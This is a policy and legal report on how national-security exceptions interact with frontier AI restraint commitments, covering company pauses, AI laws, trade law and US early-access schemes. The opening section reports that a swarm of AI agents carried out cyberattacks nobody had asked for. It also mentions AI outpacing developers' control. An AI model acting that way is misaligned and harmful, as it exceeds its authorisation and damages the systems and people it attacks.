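# National-security exceptions to commitments to restrain frontier AI

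## What have frontier AI developers promised to hold back, and what counts as an exception for the state?

A national-security exception is a rule or practice that frees defence, intelligence or other security work from a restriction that others must follow. Many of the restrictions on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, are promises rather than laws. Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have publicly promised to test, delay or withhold their strongest models. A restraint commitment is a promise of this kind by a company or a state. Security work is excepted from the commitment when a government body receives a model earlier than the commitment allows, with fewer safeguards than it requires, or in secret.

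The promises have changed a good deal. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, once promised to stop training any model that crossed specific danger thresholds. It later dropped that promise, as PC Gamer reported, and instead promised to implement safeguards and publish safety evaluations. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the world could become less safe.

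By September 2026 the company's chief executive was asking for restraint again, in another form. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the industry to slow the rate at which it improves its models, for two reasons. First, AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement), which could outpace developers' ability to understand and control their systems. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Under Amodei's "pacing", companies could continue training models but would take enough time to align them (make them behave as intended) and safeguard them, and outside evaluators would confirm the result.

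### Four things a developer can hold back

A promise to "hold back" a model can refer to quite different acts, and an exception looks different for each.

| Restraint on | What the developer holds back | What an exception for the state would permit |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The computation that produces a new model | A training run for a government customer during a pause |
| Internal use | Work with a finished model by the company's own staff and software agents, including research on its successor | A government project inside the company while other internal work waits |
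| General release | Access for the public or ordinary paying customers | Delivery to an agency or armed force before the public |
| Safeguards | Any version without the usual filters, refusals and monitoring | A version for a security agency with some of these protections off |

A company can train a model and let its engineers use it for months without releasing it to the public. It can also sell a model worldwide while refusing everyone an unfiltered version. Training, internal use, general release and supplying an unfiltered version are therefore separate acts, and a promise about one does not bind the company on the other three. A company that gives an agency an unreleased model does not break any promise about training, and it may not break a promise that only delays general release.

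A release is public by nature, but training and internal use are both much harder for outsiders to observe. In June 2026, Anthropic described training runs as "far easier to conceal than missile silos", according to Quartz (2026). A secret exception for training or internal use could therefore last a long time before anyone relying on the promise found out.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

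On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and the leaders of six US companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AISN #83*, the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, that "super intelligence" here is simply Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the company signatories as Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Elon Musk for xAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia.

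The Accord commits each company to four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also keep models from hacking or accessing technical systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
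3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the control teams and from the internal and external auditors, and sees to it that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) includes a closing passage that says it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law, and commits the companies to them whether or not that happens.

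Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves and that the Accord was morally binding, a description that does not imply legal force. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that he also compared it to a constitution. Participants disagreed about how much they had settled. Amodei called the document only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

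Of the four kinds of restraint, the Accord deals almost entirely with safeguards and checks on them. None of its layers requires a company to postpone a training run, restrict its staff's use of a model or withhold a release. A company might do any of these to meet its duty to fix problems, but that is its own choice.

The wording that webindia123 reproduces does not mention government, military or defensive use. Neither do the layers quoted directly in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). This does not imply an exemption, because the duties fall on companies that train and deploy frontier models, whoever the customer is. On a plain reading, they cover a model for an army as well as one for a bank.

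The phrase "in unintended ways" narrows the promise by excluding cases where an operator intends a model to break into a system. This exclusion applies equally to an intelligence agency and to a private firm testing a client's defences, so it is not an exception specific to the state.

### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

The Accord does not address timing, the main subject of the measures Anthropic announced two months later. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlined possible US legislation and described steps the company had already taken alone.

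The best known of these concerns pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast body of data. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the learned numbers that make up a model and that a thief would need to copy. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post, reproduces the announcement. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. The company would extend it if necessary, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

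Estimates of how much the delay restrains developers differ. Amodei considers six weeks very substantial, because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, cites a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this estimate is somewhat too low.

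Another question is whether anyone can check the commitment. One reader of the LessWrong post asked whether Anthropic had merely finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an insider would blow the whistle on a sham. Amodei's first essay treats embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access like an employee's, as the key to verifying any pacing commitment. Three organisations had such access by the end of November: the AI evaluator METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

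Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models. The pause has no set end date and will last until the company improves its misuse classifiers, the programs that screen a model's traffic for harmful use, which it had found below the standard that more capable models require. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes the aim as keeping safety and security measures in step with development. The six weeks in the title of CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) refer to pretraining, not to the pause on general release. CyberScoop also quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and limited its use while testing continued.

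The last measure is a 14-day wait after Anthropic trains a model that "advances the frontier", before the company uses it for research meant to make future models more capable. Other internal work with the new model, such as safety testing, can start at once. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment, and Amodei would like the law to require 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

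The passages announcing the pretraining delay and the release hold don't mention government, military or defensive use, and neither does Lotz's account of the waiting period. Amodei discusses defence in general terms earlier in the essay. He expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously, and he insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first. A government could cite either view when asking for an exception, but neither is itself an exception.

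Taken literally, a hold on "general release" does not cover delivery to a selected group, public or private. The proposed legislation is similarly unclear. It would let the government block internal training and deployment as well as "commercial model releases", but that phrase leaves unclear whether a contract with a defence ministry would count. The announcement also cannot show whether any government is using a model that Anthropic is withholding from the public.

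### Access classes and the routes to an exception

A developer can keep a model in-house, sell it to anyone, or choose from a range of arrangements in between for particular users. An access class is a group, such as evaluators, cyber defenders, armed forces or allied governments, to which a developer gives access on separate terms. These terms may differ from the public's in timing, safeguards or secrecy.

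An access class counts as a national-security exception when the group does security work and the commitment would otherwise have denied it the model, or that version of the model. If a developer promises to keep a model from the public and says at the outset that a named testing body will have it, the testing is part of the promise. The classification is less clear when early access fits the wording of a promise about general release but not what most people took the promise to mean. Much of the disagreement over exceptions concerns such cases.

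Governments and their partners reach such access by four routes.

A legal carve-out is a clause that excludes security work from a law. The European Union's AI Act, for example, does not apply to AI systems insofar as they are used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes.

Classified evaluation is government testing whose methods, thresholds or results are secret by law. Under US Executive Order 14409, for instance, a classified threshold of cyber capability determines which models count as "covered".

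In cyber-defence use, a developer gives a model early to people who will use it to find and repair weaknesses in software. Anthropic did this with its Mythos-class model. *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Amodei, answering critics who accused the company of caring mainly about winning the race, disclosed that it had held the model back for four months. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026) that Anthropic had trained the model by February, opened it only to a very small number of partners for strengthening cyber defences, and released it to the public in June once its protections were ready. Partners qualified by their defensive purpose, which a private company can have as readily as a state.

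Allied access means giving a friendly country's government access to a model. In 2024 Anthropic let Britain's AI Safety Institute and its American counterpart test an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release.

Security agencies have practical reasons to want a model early. A model that can find flaws in software helps whoever has it first, and an agency that gets it before criminals and foreign services do has time to repair the flaws it finds. Amodei credited the four months with giving many companies a similar head start. Agencies also know things about threats that a company's own testers do not. By Amodei's estimate, US frontier companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a four-month delay that also bound the US government would use up a third or more of that lead. But an exception can harm those who rely on the promise. In the June statement that Quartz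 reported, Anthropic argued that a credible slowdown needs several well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, each able to verify that the others have stopped, because "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous". A rival that pauses in good faith loses ground if work continues elsewhere for a security customer, and a foreign government would have more to fear from that work than a rival company would. If a company withholds a model because criminals might misuse it, giving a vetted team of defenders supervised access does little to weaken the promise, but if several companies delay training to slow a race, one secret training run for a defence ministry is enough to defeat the purpose.

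## How do AI laws and trade law write the national-security exception, and can anyone review it?

The drafters of a law or treaty usually have to decide whether it covers security work, whereas a company can announce a pause without mentioning governments. Their wording affects how much security work is exempt, and whether anyone besides the government concerned can check that the exemption applies. The EU's AI Act excludes systems that serve security purposes "exclusively". The Council of Europe's AI convention excludes activities "related to" national security, which is a much looser link. California and New York have no general exclusion and instead leave some government activity out of a definition. World trade law allows a state to take action that "it considers necessary".

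### The EU AI Act

Article 2(3) of the AI Act does not affect EU member states' powers over national security, whichever body a state entrusts with the work. It also excludes AI systems to the extent that anyone, whether an army or a private contractor, sells, installs or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Systems that are not sold or installed in the EU are also excluded if their output is used there only for those purposes. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, a law firm's guide, prints the article with its recitals, the explanatory notes that accompany an EU law. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change Article 2(3), as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

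"Exclusively" refers to the purpose of a particular sale or use, so the same technology can be inside the Act in one setting and outside it in another. Recital 24 deals with the mixed cases:

- If a company sells a system for both defence and civilian purposes, the Act covers the system and the company must comply. Armed forces can still use it for defence outside the Act.
- If an army adopts a system sold for civilian purposes, with or without modifying it, the army's use is outside the Act.
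- If someone uses a military system for humanitarian work or law enforcement, even temporarily, the Act applies. Whoever uses it that way must make sure that it complies.

A developer therefore cannot exempt a general product from the Act by selling it to a military buyer. If a model has millions of ordinary customers, the exclusion covers the ministry's use of it but does little to reduce the seller's obligations.

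It is less clear whether the exclusion covers general-purpose models. The Act distinguishes an AI system from a general-purpose AI model, which a developer can build into many systems. Article 2(3) excludes only "AI systems", whereas the exclusions for scientific research and pre-release testing cover "AI systems or AI models". On a literal reading, a company that supplied a bare model only to a defence ministry would still have a model provider's duties, as long as the supply counted as placing the model on the EU market. The Act defines that as supply in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free, and a defence contract would probably qualify.

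The ministry's government could reply that Article 2(3) protects its powers over national security without distinguishing systems from models, and that regulating its supplier arguably interferes with those powers. It could also argue that the reasons in recital 24 apply to both systems and models: the EU treaty leaves national security to each member state, and public international law is a better framework for military AI. The literal reading still seems stronger, because the drafters mentioned models elsewhere in the same article when they meant to include them.

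Article 2(8) matters more than the security exclusion for restraint on training. It exempts civilian and military research, testing and development before release, except for testing in real-world conditions, so a developer that trained a model for an army during a pause would hardly need the security exclusion.

Article 2(3) does not make a government's own view of its purpose decisive, so a regulator or court can in principle ask whether a use was exclusively military. The European Union's amending regulation of July 2026 provides for the AI Office, the EU's AI regulator, to request information, inspect premises and fine companies over the systems it supervises. But much of the evidence about use would be inside the ministry using the system. The exception's boundary is also hard to draw, because law enforcement and public security remain under the Act. *The AI Act National Security Exception*,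 an essay on the legal site Verfassungsblog, warns that public security is difficult to separate from national security. One example is a counter-terrorism tool that police share with an intelligence service.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted its Framework Convention on AI in 2024. The treaty binds states, which must then deal with AI activities by public bodies and companies. Under Article 3, a state need not apply the treaty to activities related to protecting its national security interests, whoever carries them out. The treaty entirely excludes "matters relating to national defence", wording the drafters took from the Council's statute.

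Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the national-security clause a "blanket exemption". The phrase fairly describes the clause's breadth, since a company's research for an intelligence agency could easily be "related to" national security. The Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024) describes some limits. The exemption applies only insofar as an activity concerns national security, so a dual-use system stays under the convention for its other uses. Exempt activities must still comply with international law. If they interfere with human rights, they need a legal basis and must be necessary and proportionate. The report also states that it is not an authoritative interpretation of the convention.

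These limits could help a person whom an agency had placed under AI surveillance, but they would hardly help a rival developer that had paused because it trusted a promise that a security agency was secretly evading.

Under the AI convention, a conference of member states handles follow-up. A complainant who wanted a binding ruling on an exempt activity would have to turn to other law, such as the European Convention on Human Rights and its court. A June 2025 European Commission proposal, reproduced by EU Monitor, describes the AI Act as the main EU law for implementing the AI convention and notes that both exclude national security. But the exclusions differ. A company that sells one system to both an intelligence agency and hospitals must comply with the AI Act for the whole product, while the AI convention lets a state exempt whatever part of the work relates to security.

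### California and New York

California's SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), regulates frontier developers mainly by requiring disclosure. So does New York's RAISE Act, in the version set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Both laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and place the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a transparency report by the day they deploy a new model. They must also regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. New York's governor signed the amended act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

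Both laws exclude risk from "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definition of catastrophic risk, but neither exempts defence or intelligence work as such. They define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in certain ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. California added the exclusion by amendment, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. A developer therefore need not assess the danger of a lawful military operation that uses its model, though it must still assess the danger that the model escapes its control.

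A court can test whether an activity is "lawful", because an agency's belief alone does not make it so. The EU text expressly covers private firms, but a Californian court would have to decide whether a company's work for an agency counts as activity of the federal government.

Under both states' laws, a developer also does not "deploy" a model by giving it to a third party for the "primary purpose" of developing or evaluating it. A government testing body can therefore have a model months before the public without triggering a transparency report. "Primary" is looser than the EU's "exclusively", so an agency that mainly tested a model but also ran it on a few live intelligence problems might still qualify.

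When developers do publish, they may redact material to protect US national security. They must describe the character and justification of each redaction as far as the security concern permits, and keep the full text for five years. This technique leaves more of a record than the others, because readers learn that something is missing and roughly why, and the original still exists if an investigator later obtains the right to see it.

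Only California added a clause about federal contracts. Where SB 53 "strictly conflicts" with a frontier developer's contract with a federal body, the contract prevails, so the two parties can create an exception themselves. A contract that made reporting inconvenient would not be enough, but one that forbade the company to reveal a model's existence might be. The act does not require either party to tell California about such a term. The state's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation, and a court could then examine the supposed conflict, but the Attorney General would first have to find out about it.

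New York's law has no equivalent clause, and its listed exceptions cover only academic research and Empire AI, a research consortium. But the law regulates only nongovernmental "persons", so a federal agency that trained its own model would not count as a frontier developer.

### Self-judging clauses and the WTO

None of these AI laws expressly lets a government decide for itself whether its conduct qualifies. A clause that does is called self-judging, and the best-known example is in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the World Trade Organization's main treaty on goods. Article XXI(b) lets a state take "action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The action must also fall under one of three headings: nuclear materials, arms and military supplies, or a "time of war or other emergency in international relations".

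*Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019) was the first case in which a panel interpreted the article, according to the Jean Monnet Program's *Unit 7 Security Exceptions* (2025). In 2016 Russia barred Ukrainian road and rail freight bound for Kazakhstan from crossing the Ukraine–Russia border. Trucks and trains had to enter from Belarus instead, with identification seals and registration cards, and Russia soon banned some goods from transit altogether. Ukraine complained that the restrictions broke trade rules. Russia invoked the emergency heading and argued that the panel could only note that it had done so.

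According to the panel's report (WTO, 2019), Russia argued that a trade body could not determine a country's essential security interests or decide whether an emergency existed. The United States, a third party in the case, first wrote that the panel lacked authority to review the matter. It later accepted that the panel had jurisdiction but called the dispute "non-justiciable", meaning that judges had no legal criteria for assessing a state's view of its own security.

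These arguments are serious because governments often act on intelligence they cannot show to a foreign tribunal, and trade lawyers are not experts in military threats. Ukraine answered that total discretion would let a state decide the outcome of its own case. It also pointed out that the treaty would have had no reason to list separate circumstances if governments had that discretion.

The panel rejected Russia's claim that its decision was beyond review. IELP Blog's *The Russia - Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (2019) reproduces the main passages, which divide the question into three parts:

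1. The panel decides for itself whether one of the listed circumstances exists. It defined an emergency in international relations as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state.
2. The state decides which of its security interests are essential, but it must do so in good faith and describe them well enough to show that they are genuine. The further the situation is from armed conflict, the more specific the description must be.
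3. The state decides whether its measures are necessary. The panel asks only whether they are plausible as a way of protecting the interests in question.

The panel then ruled for Russia, finding that an emergency had existed since 2014 and that the transit restrictions were plausible responses to it. The exception was therefore reviewable, but the panel's review of necessity was very lenient. IELP Blog doubted that the United States would comply if a panel ruled against its national-security tariffs. In December 2022, WTO panels ruled against the US steel and aluminium tariffs, and the US government rejected their findings.

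GATT would rarely apply directly to a dispute about frontier AI, because it covers goods, and access to a model over the internet looks more like a service, which comes under a separate WTO agreement. But its wording is an obvious template for a treaty on pausing AI development. If states copied Article XXI(b), a tribunal could check for itself whether a war or emergency existed. Its review of necessity would be much weaker, since almost any government could plausibly claim that a stronger model would help protect its networks. If states copied the phrase "which it considers" but omitted the list of circumstances, the tribunal could review little except good faith.

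Article XXI(a) could weaken an AI treaty more. It lets a state withhold any information whose disclosure "it considers contrary to its essential security interests", without limiting this to listed circumstances. In the transit case, Ukraine argued that Russia could not use this provision to avoid proving its defence. A pause that relied on inspecting data centres would be very hard to verify if any party could withhold its records on those terms.

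### Private firms and the *Privacy International* ruling

The EU's Court of Justice has also limited security exceptions by asking whose conduct a rule governs. *Privacy International* (case C-623/17) concerned a British law that let the authorities require telecoms and internet providers to send traffic and location data in bulk to the security and intelligence agencies. The EU treaty leaves national security to member states, so the law might have seemed beyond the court's reach.

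The court held otherwise in October 2020. According to its summary, the EU's directive on electronic privacy applies to national laws that require providers to process data, even for national security (CJEU, 2020). The treaty's exemption covers what intelligence agencies do themselves, but not the activities of the companies they call on, according to European Law Blog's *Bulk data interception/retention judgments of the CJEU* (2020). The CJEU (2020) then ruled that EU law prohibits the "general and indiscriminate transmission" of such data to the agencies.

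This reasoning applies best when a government orders an AI developer to hand over its users' conversations. The AI Act leaves EU law on personal data and confidential communications in force, and the order would concern a private company's handling of data. The court might find that the electronic privacy directive does not cover a chatbot service, but general data-protection law would raise a similar question.

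The reasoning in *Privacy International* applies less well to a system built only for an army. The Act excludes such systems "regardless of the type of entity", so the distinction between company and agency that decided the case makes no difference. *The AI Act National Security Exception* argues that this contravenes the earlier case law and that a future ruling could bring the Act back into line. A good reply is that the court decided how far the treaty keeps national security away from EU law, and a legislature can choose to regulate less than the treaty allows. The decision is more useful where the Act's wording is uncertain, as with a general-purpose model supplied only to a ministry. A court could reason that selling the model is the company's own commercial activity, whatever the customer wants it for.

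The ruling has almost no bearing on voluntary restraint commitments. The British providers were under legal orders, and EU legislation already governed their handling of the data. A developer that promises to withhold a model and then sells it to a ministry under an ordinary contract may be breaking its word, but the ruling does not make that promise a duty under EU law.

### One model, two customers

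Suppose a developer sells a frontier model to the public in Europe and the United States and supplies the same model to a defence ministry for military planning. For the two state laws, assume the ministry is the US defence department.

| Text | Sale to the public | Supply to the ministry | Who can review the exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The developer must comply | The ministry's defence use is outside the Act | Regulators and EU courts |
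| Council of Europe convention | The state must address the risks, by law or by other measures | The state need not apply the convention | Mainly other member states; human-rights courts under their own treaties |
| SB 53 | The developer must publish its framework and a report | The reporting duty remains, but risk from lawful federal activity does not count and a conflicting federal contract prevails | California's Attorney General, through the courts |
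| RAISE Act | Much the same, from January 2027 | As in California, but without the contract clause | New York's Attorney General, through the courts |
| GATT Article XXI | No direct rule | No direct rule; the exception matters only if a state restricts trade | A WTO panel, in part |

The results differ more if the ministry gets the model three months before the public. Under the AI Act, a finished system that only the ministry uses is outside the law until the public launch. If the developer delivers the model alone rather than a finished system, its duties may begin at delivery under a literal reading of Article 2(3). In California and New York, supplying a model for actual use counts as deployment regardless of the customer, so the developer must publish a transparency report by the day the ministry receives the model. That would make secret early access difficult, unless the ministry is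 mainly evaluating the model or, in California, a federal contract forbids publication.

If only the armed forces use a version of a model without filters, the AI Act does not cover that version, even though it covers the public one. The state laws require a new report for a "substantially modified version" of a model. Retraining a model to refuse fewer requests would probably count as a substantial modification, but switching off a separate program that screens its traffic might not, because the model itself would be unchanged.

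The state laws would be less favourable to a foreign government's ministry. They exempt only the lawful activity of the US federal government, and they allow redaction on security grounds only to protect US national security. If Britain's defence ministry wanted early use of a Californian developer's model, the developer would have to publish a report that it might be able to withhold under a contract with the Pentagon.

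## How does the US government get early access, and what does classified evaluation hide?

US agencies get unreleased frontier models by agreement with the developers, through two channels. The older is a set of testing agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. The newer is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It gives the central role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's networks. Both channels allow classified evaluation, which can make it hard for outsiders to tell whether a developer has kept a promise that depends on the results.

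### The CAISI agreements

*CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a statement from NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI have had similar agreements since August 2024. CAISI has renegotiated those to match the Trump administration's priorities, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. The agreements let government staff evaluate models before and after release. By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased state-of-the-art models. NIST did not name those models or give any results.

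Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, for a sound technical reason. If a model refuses to write code to break into a computer system, the tester learns that the refusal works, but not whether the model could write the code if someone bypassed its safeguards. However, this means a government body regularly receives the kind of version that developers promise to keep from everyone else.

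If CAISI only measures an unsafeguarded version of a model on an isolated computer, the arrangement does little to weaken the promise. But the agreements also support testing in classified environments, and evaluators from across government may take part. They give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists from several agencies. NIST does not explain in its statement what happens to an unsafeguarded version after a test, or whether an agency that helped test it may keep using it.

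The public has never been entitled to much information about this work. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. CAISI did publish reports on some of its reviews. But Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal story, based on unnamed sources, that administration officials told CAISI in June 2026 to pause the reports while the government put the new executive order into effect.

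### Executive Order 14409, step by step

The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the full text of the order. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up the following process, in consultation with other agencies:

1. The agencies build a classified benchmarking process, which measures the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models.
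2. The NSA's director determines the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director must first consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials.
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered.
4. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners".
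5. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners. These organisations get the model early, to promote "secure innovation" and to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

The benchmark tests only hacking, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at breaking into computers would not be covered. Tech Policy Press criticised the order for leaving out privacy, civil liberties and public safety. CAISI's agreements concern national-security capabilities in general, so a developer may face two government tests that measure different things.

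Companies can choose whether to hand over a model, but they cannot refuse the government's classification of it. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* quotes a post by Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." In practice, the NSA would struggle to benchmark a model it could not run, so a company that stayed out could probably avoid the label until its model went on sale. A company that takes part may not learn how its model scored, because officials share assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

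Under the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to other trusted partners, although news reports often describe them as the 30 days before public release. The order sets no limit on how long those partners may have the model before the public does. Anthropic gave its Mythos model to selected cyber defenders about four months before releasing it to the public. If a government had received the model 30 days before the defenders, it would have had it about five months before the public.

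The order does not limit the government to testing during that time. It refers to "access", subject to appropriate requirements on confidentiality, security, "use" and nondisclosure, and leaves the content of those requirements to the voluntary framework. Another section directs CISA to help agencies, local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure obtain covered models where appropriate.

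Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a related memorandum, NSPM-11. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs security agencies and industry to give national-security staff wide access to the most advanced frontier models. Neither the order nor this instruction requires agencies to wait for a model's general release before using it operationally, so an evaluation could lead straight to such use unless the unpublished terms forbid it.

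The draft order that Trump was due to sign on 21 May allowed an early-access window of up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to a comparison of the draft and final orders by the lobbying firm BGR. Trump rejected the draft hours before the ceremony, telling reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. David Sacks, his AI adviser, welcomed the cut to 30 days because companies could now comply "without delaying new model releases". BGR's Sean Cooksey thought the rest of the order was substantially unchanged.

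A shorter window reduces the government's head start, which is good for anyone worried about a secret exception, but it also gives evaluators less time to find problems. The Congressional Research Service warns that the review may be too short to identify risks and that major developers may decline to take part. If Sacks is right that the process need not delay a release, the order is hard to count as a restraint on developers, because it mainly determines who sees a model first.

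Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. Critics dispute whether this is true in practice. The order also creates no right enforceable in court against the United States, so a developer that believed an agency had misused its model would need another legal basis for a claim, such as a contract.

### The unpublished framework of August 2026

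The White House announced on 3 August that it had completed the voluntary framework on time, but would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the benchmark and the threshold are classified, but that the order does not classify the framework. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that details would go only to participating companies.

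What outsiders know comes mostly from people briefed on a White House meeting with companies on 4 August. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives their account:

- A covered model is a closed one, meaning that its developer does not let others download it, with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national-security risks. The framework does not clearly define either of those conditions.
- Open models are outside the framework.
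- During the 30-day review, there are limits on which employees can reach the model. It must sit in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review.
- The government would rather receive models close to release than early versions.

If an agency used a model for an intelligence operation during the review, the logs might be the best evidence of it, but only if someone outside the agency could read them. Nobody has reported who is allowed to read them.

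The preference for nearly finished models keeps agencies away from experimental systems that a company might never sell, which limits the exception. But it also means the review comes too late to affect training, and probably after the company's own staff have used the model for some time. A developer that promised to stop training at a dangerous level of capability would get no warning from a test that began a month before release.

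Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft and submitted edits in late July, according to a Politico report that Fortune (2026) cites. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, also citing Politico, reports that the companies asked to continue A/B testing (comparing versions of a product) without government interference, and that the White House agreed. The three leading developers therefore helped shape terms that their smaller competitors and customers could not read.

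Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 3 August. Gillibrand, Schiff, Warner and colleagues (2026), in *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, asked nine questions and requested an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. They had been alarmed by the government's abrupt restrictions on an Anthropic model in June. They wanted to know, among other things:

- what public standards decide that a model is a security risk;
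- which agencies and officials make the decision;
- whether independent experts can take part in the benchmarking, and under what legal authority;
- how a company can contest a decision;
- how officials record the changes to a model that they ask a developer to make, so that federal records and freedom-of-information law still apply.

These nine questions are mostly about the government's power to hold a model back from others. None covers what agencies may do with a model while they have it and the public does not. The omission is understandable after the events of June, but even a full answer to the letter would not have explained that part of the exception.

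Other attempts to obtain the framework have produced little. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent to Trump on 9 September, urged him to publish it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, filed a freedom-of-information request on 7 August for the framework's text, list of participants and legal authority, and sued four agencies on 1 September. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) alleges that new frontier models were already going through the secret review. The government then released 132 pages with nearly all of the substance redacted, according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

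The NSA's deputy director wants access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part, DiMolfetta reported in August (*NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, 2026).

### A promise that depends on a secret test

Suppose a developer promises not to release any model if testing finds that it can break into a power grid's control systems without human help. The company's own tests are inconclusive because it has no realistic copy of such a system to attack. A government laboratory has one, and its test is classified. The company delivers the model to the government in March, gives it to trusted partners in April and releases it to the public in June, announcing that it has met all its safety commitments.

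A customer or rival developer checking this claim would first want to know whether the model was covered. The threshold is secret, and the order does not require the government to publish a list of covered models or even to count them. The company might be willing to say, but its nondisclosure terms are also unpublished, so if it says nothing, an outsider cannot tell whether the model fell below the threshold or the company is barred from discussing it.

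Classified evaluation also hides what the test involved. An evaluator who spends three weeks attacking a realistic grid with an unfiltered model learns much more than one who spends an afternoon with the filtered version, yet both could truthfully report finding no dangerous capability. Without a description of the method, "passed government testing" means very little. Campus Technology notes that customers will not know which tests the government ran, what counted as a pass or how two models compare.

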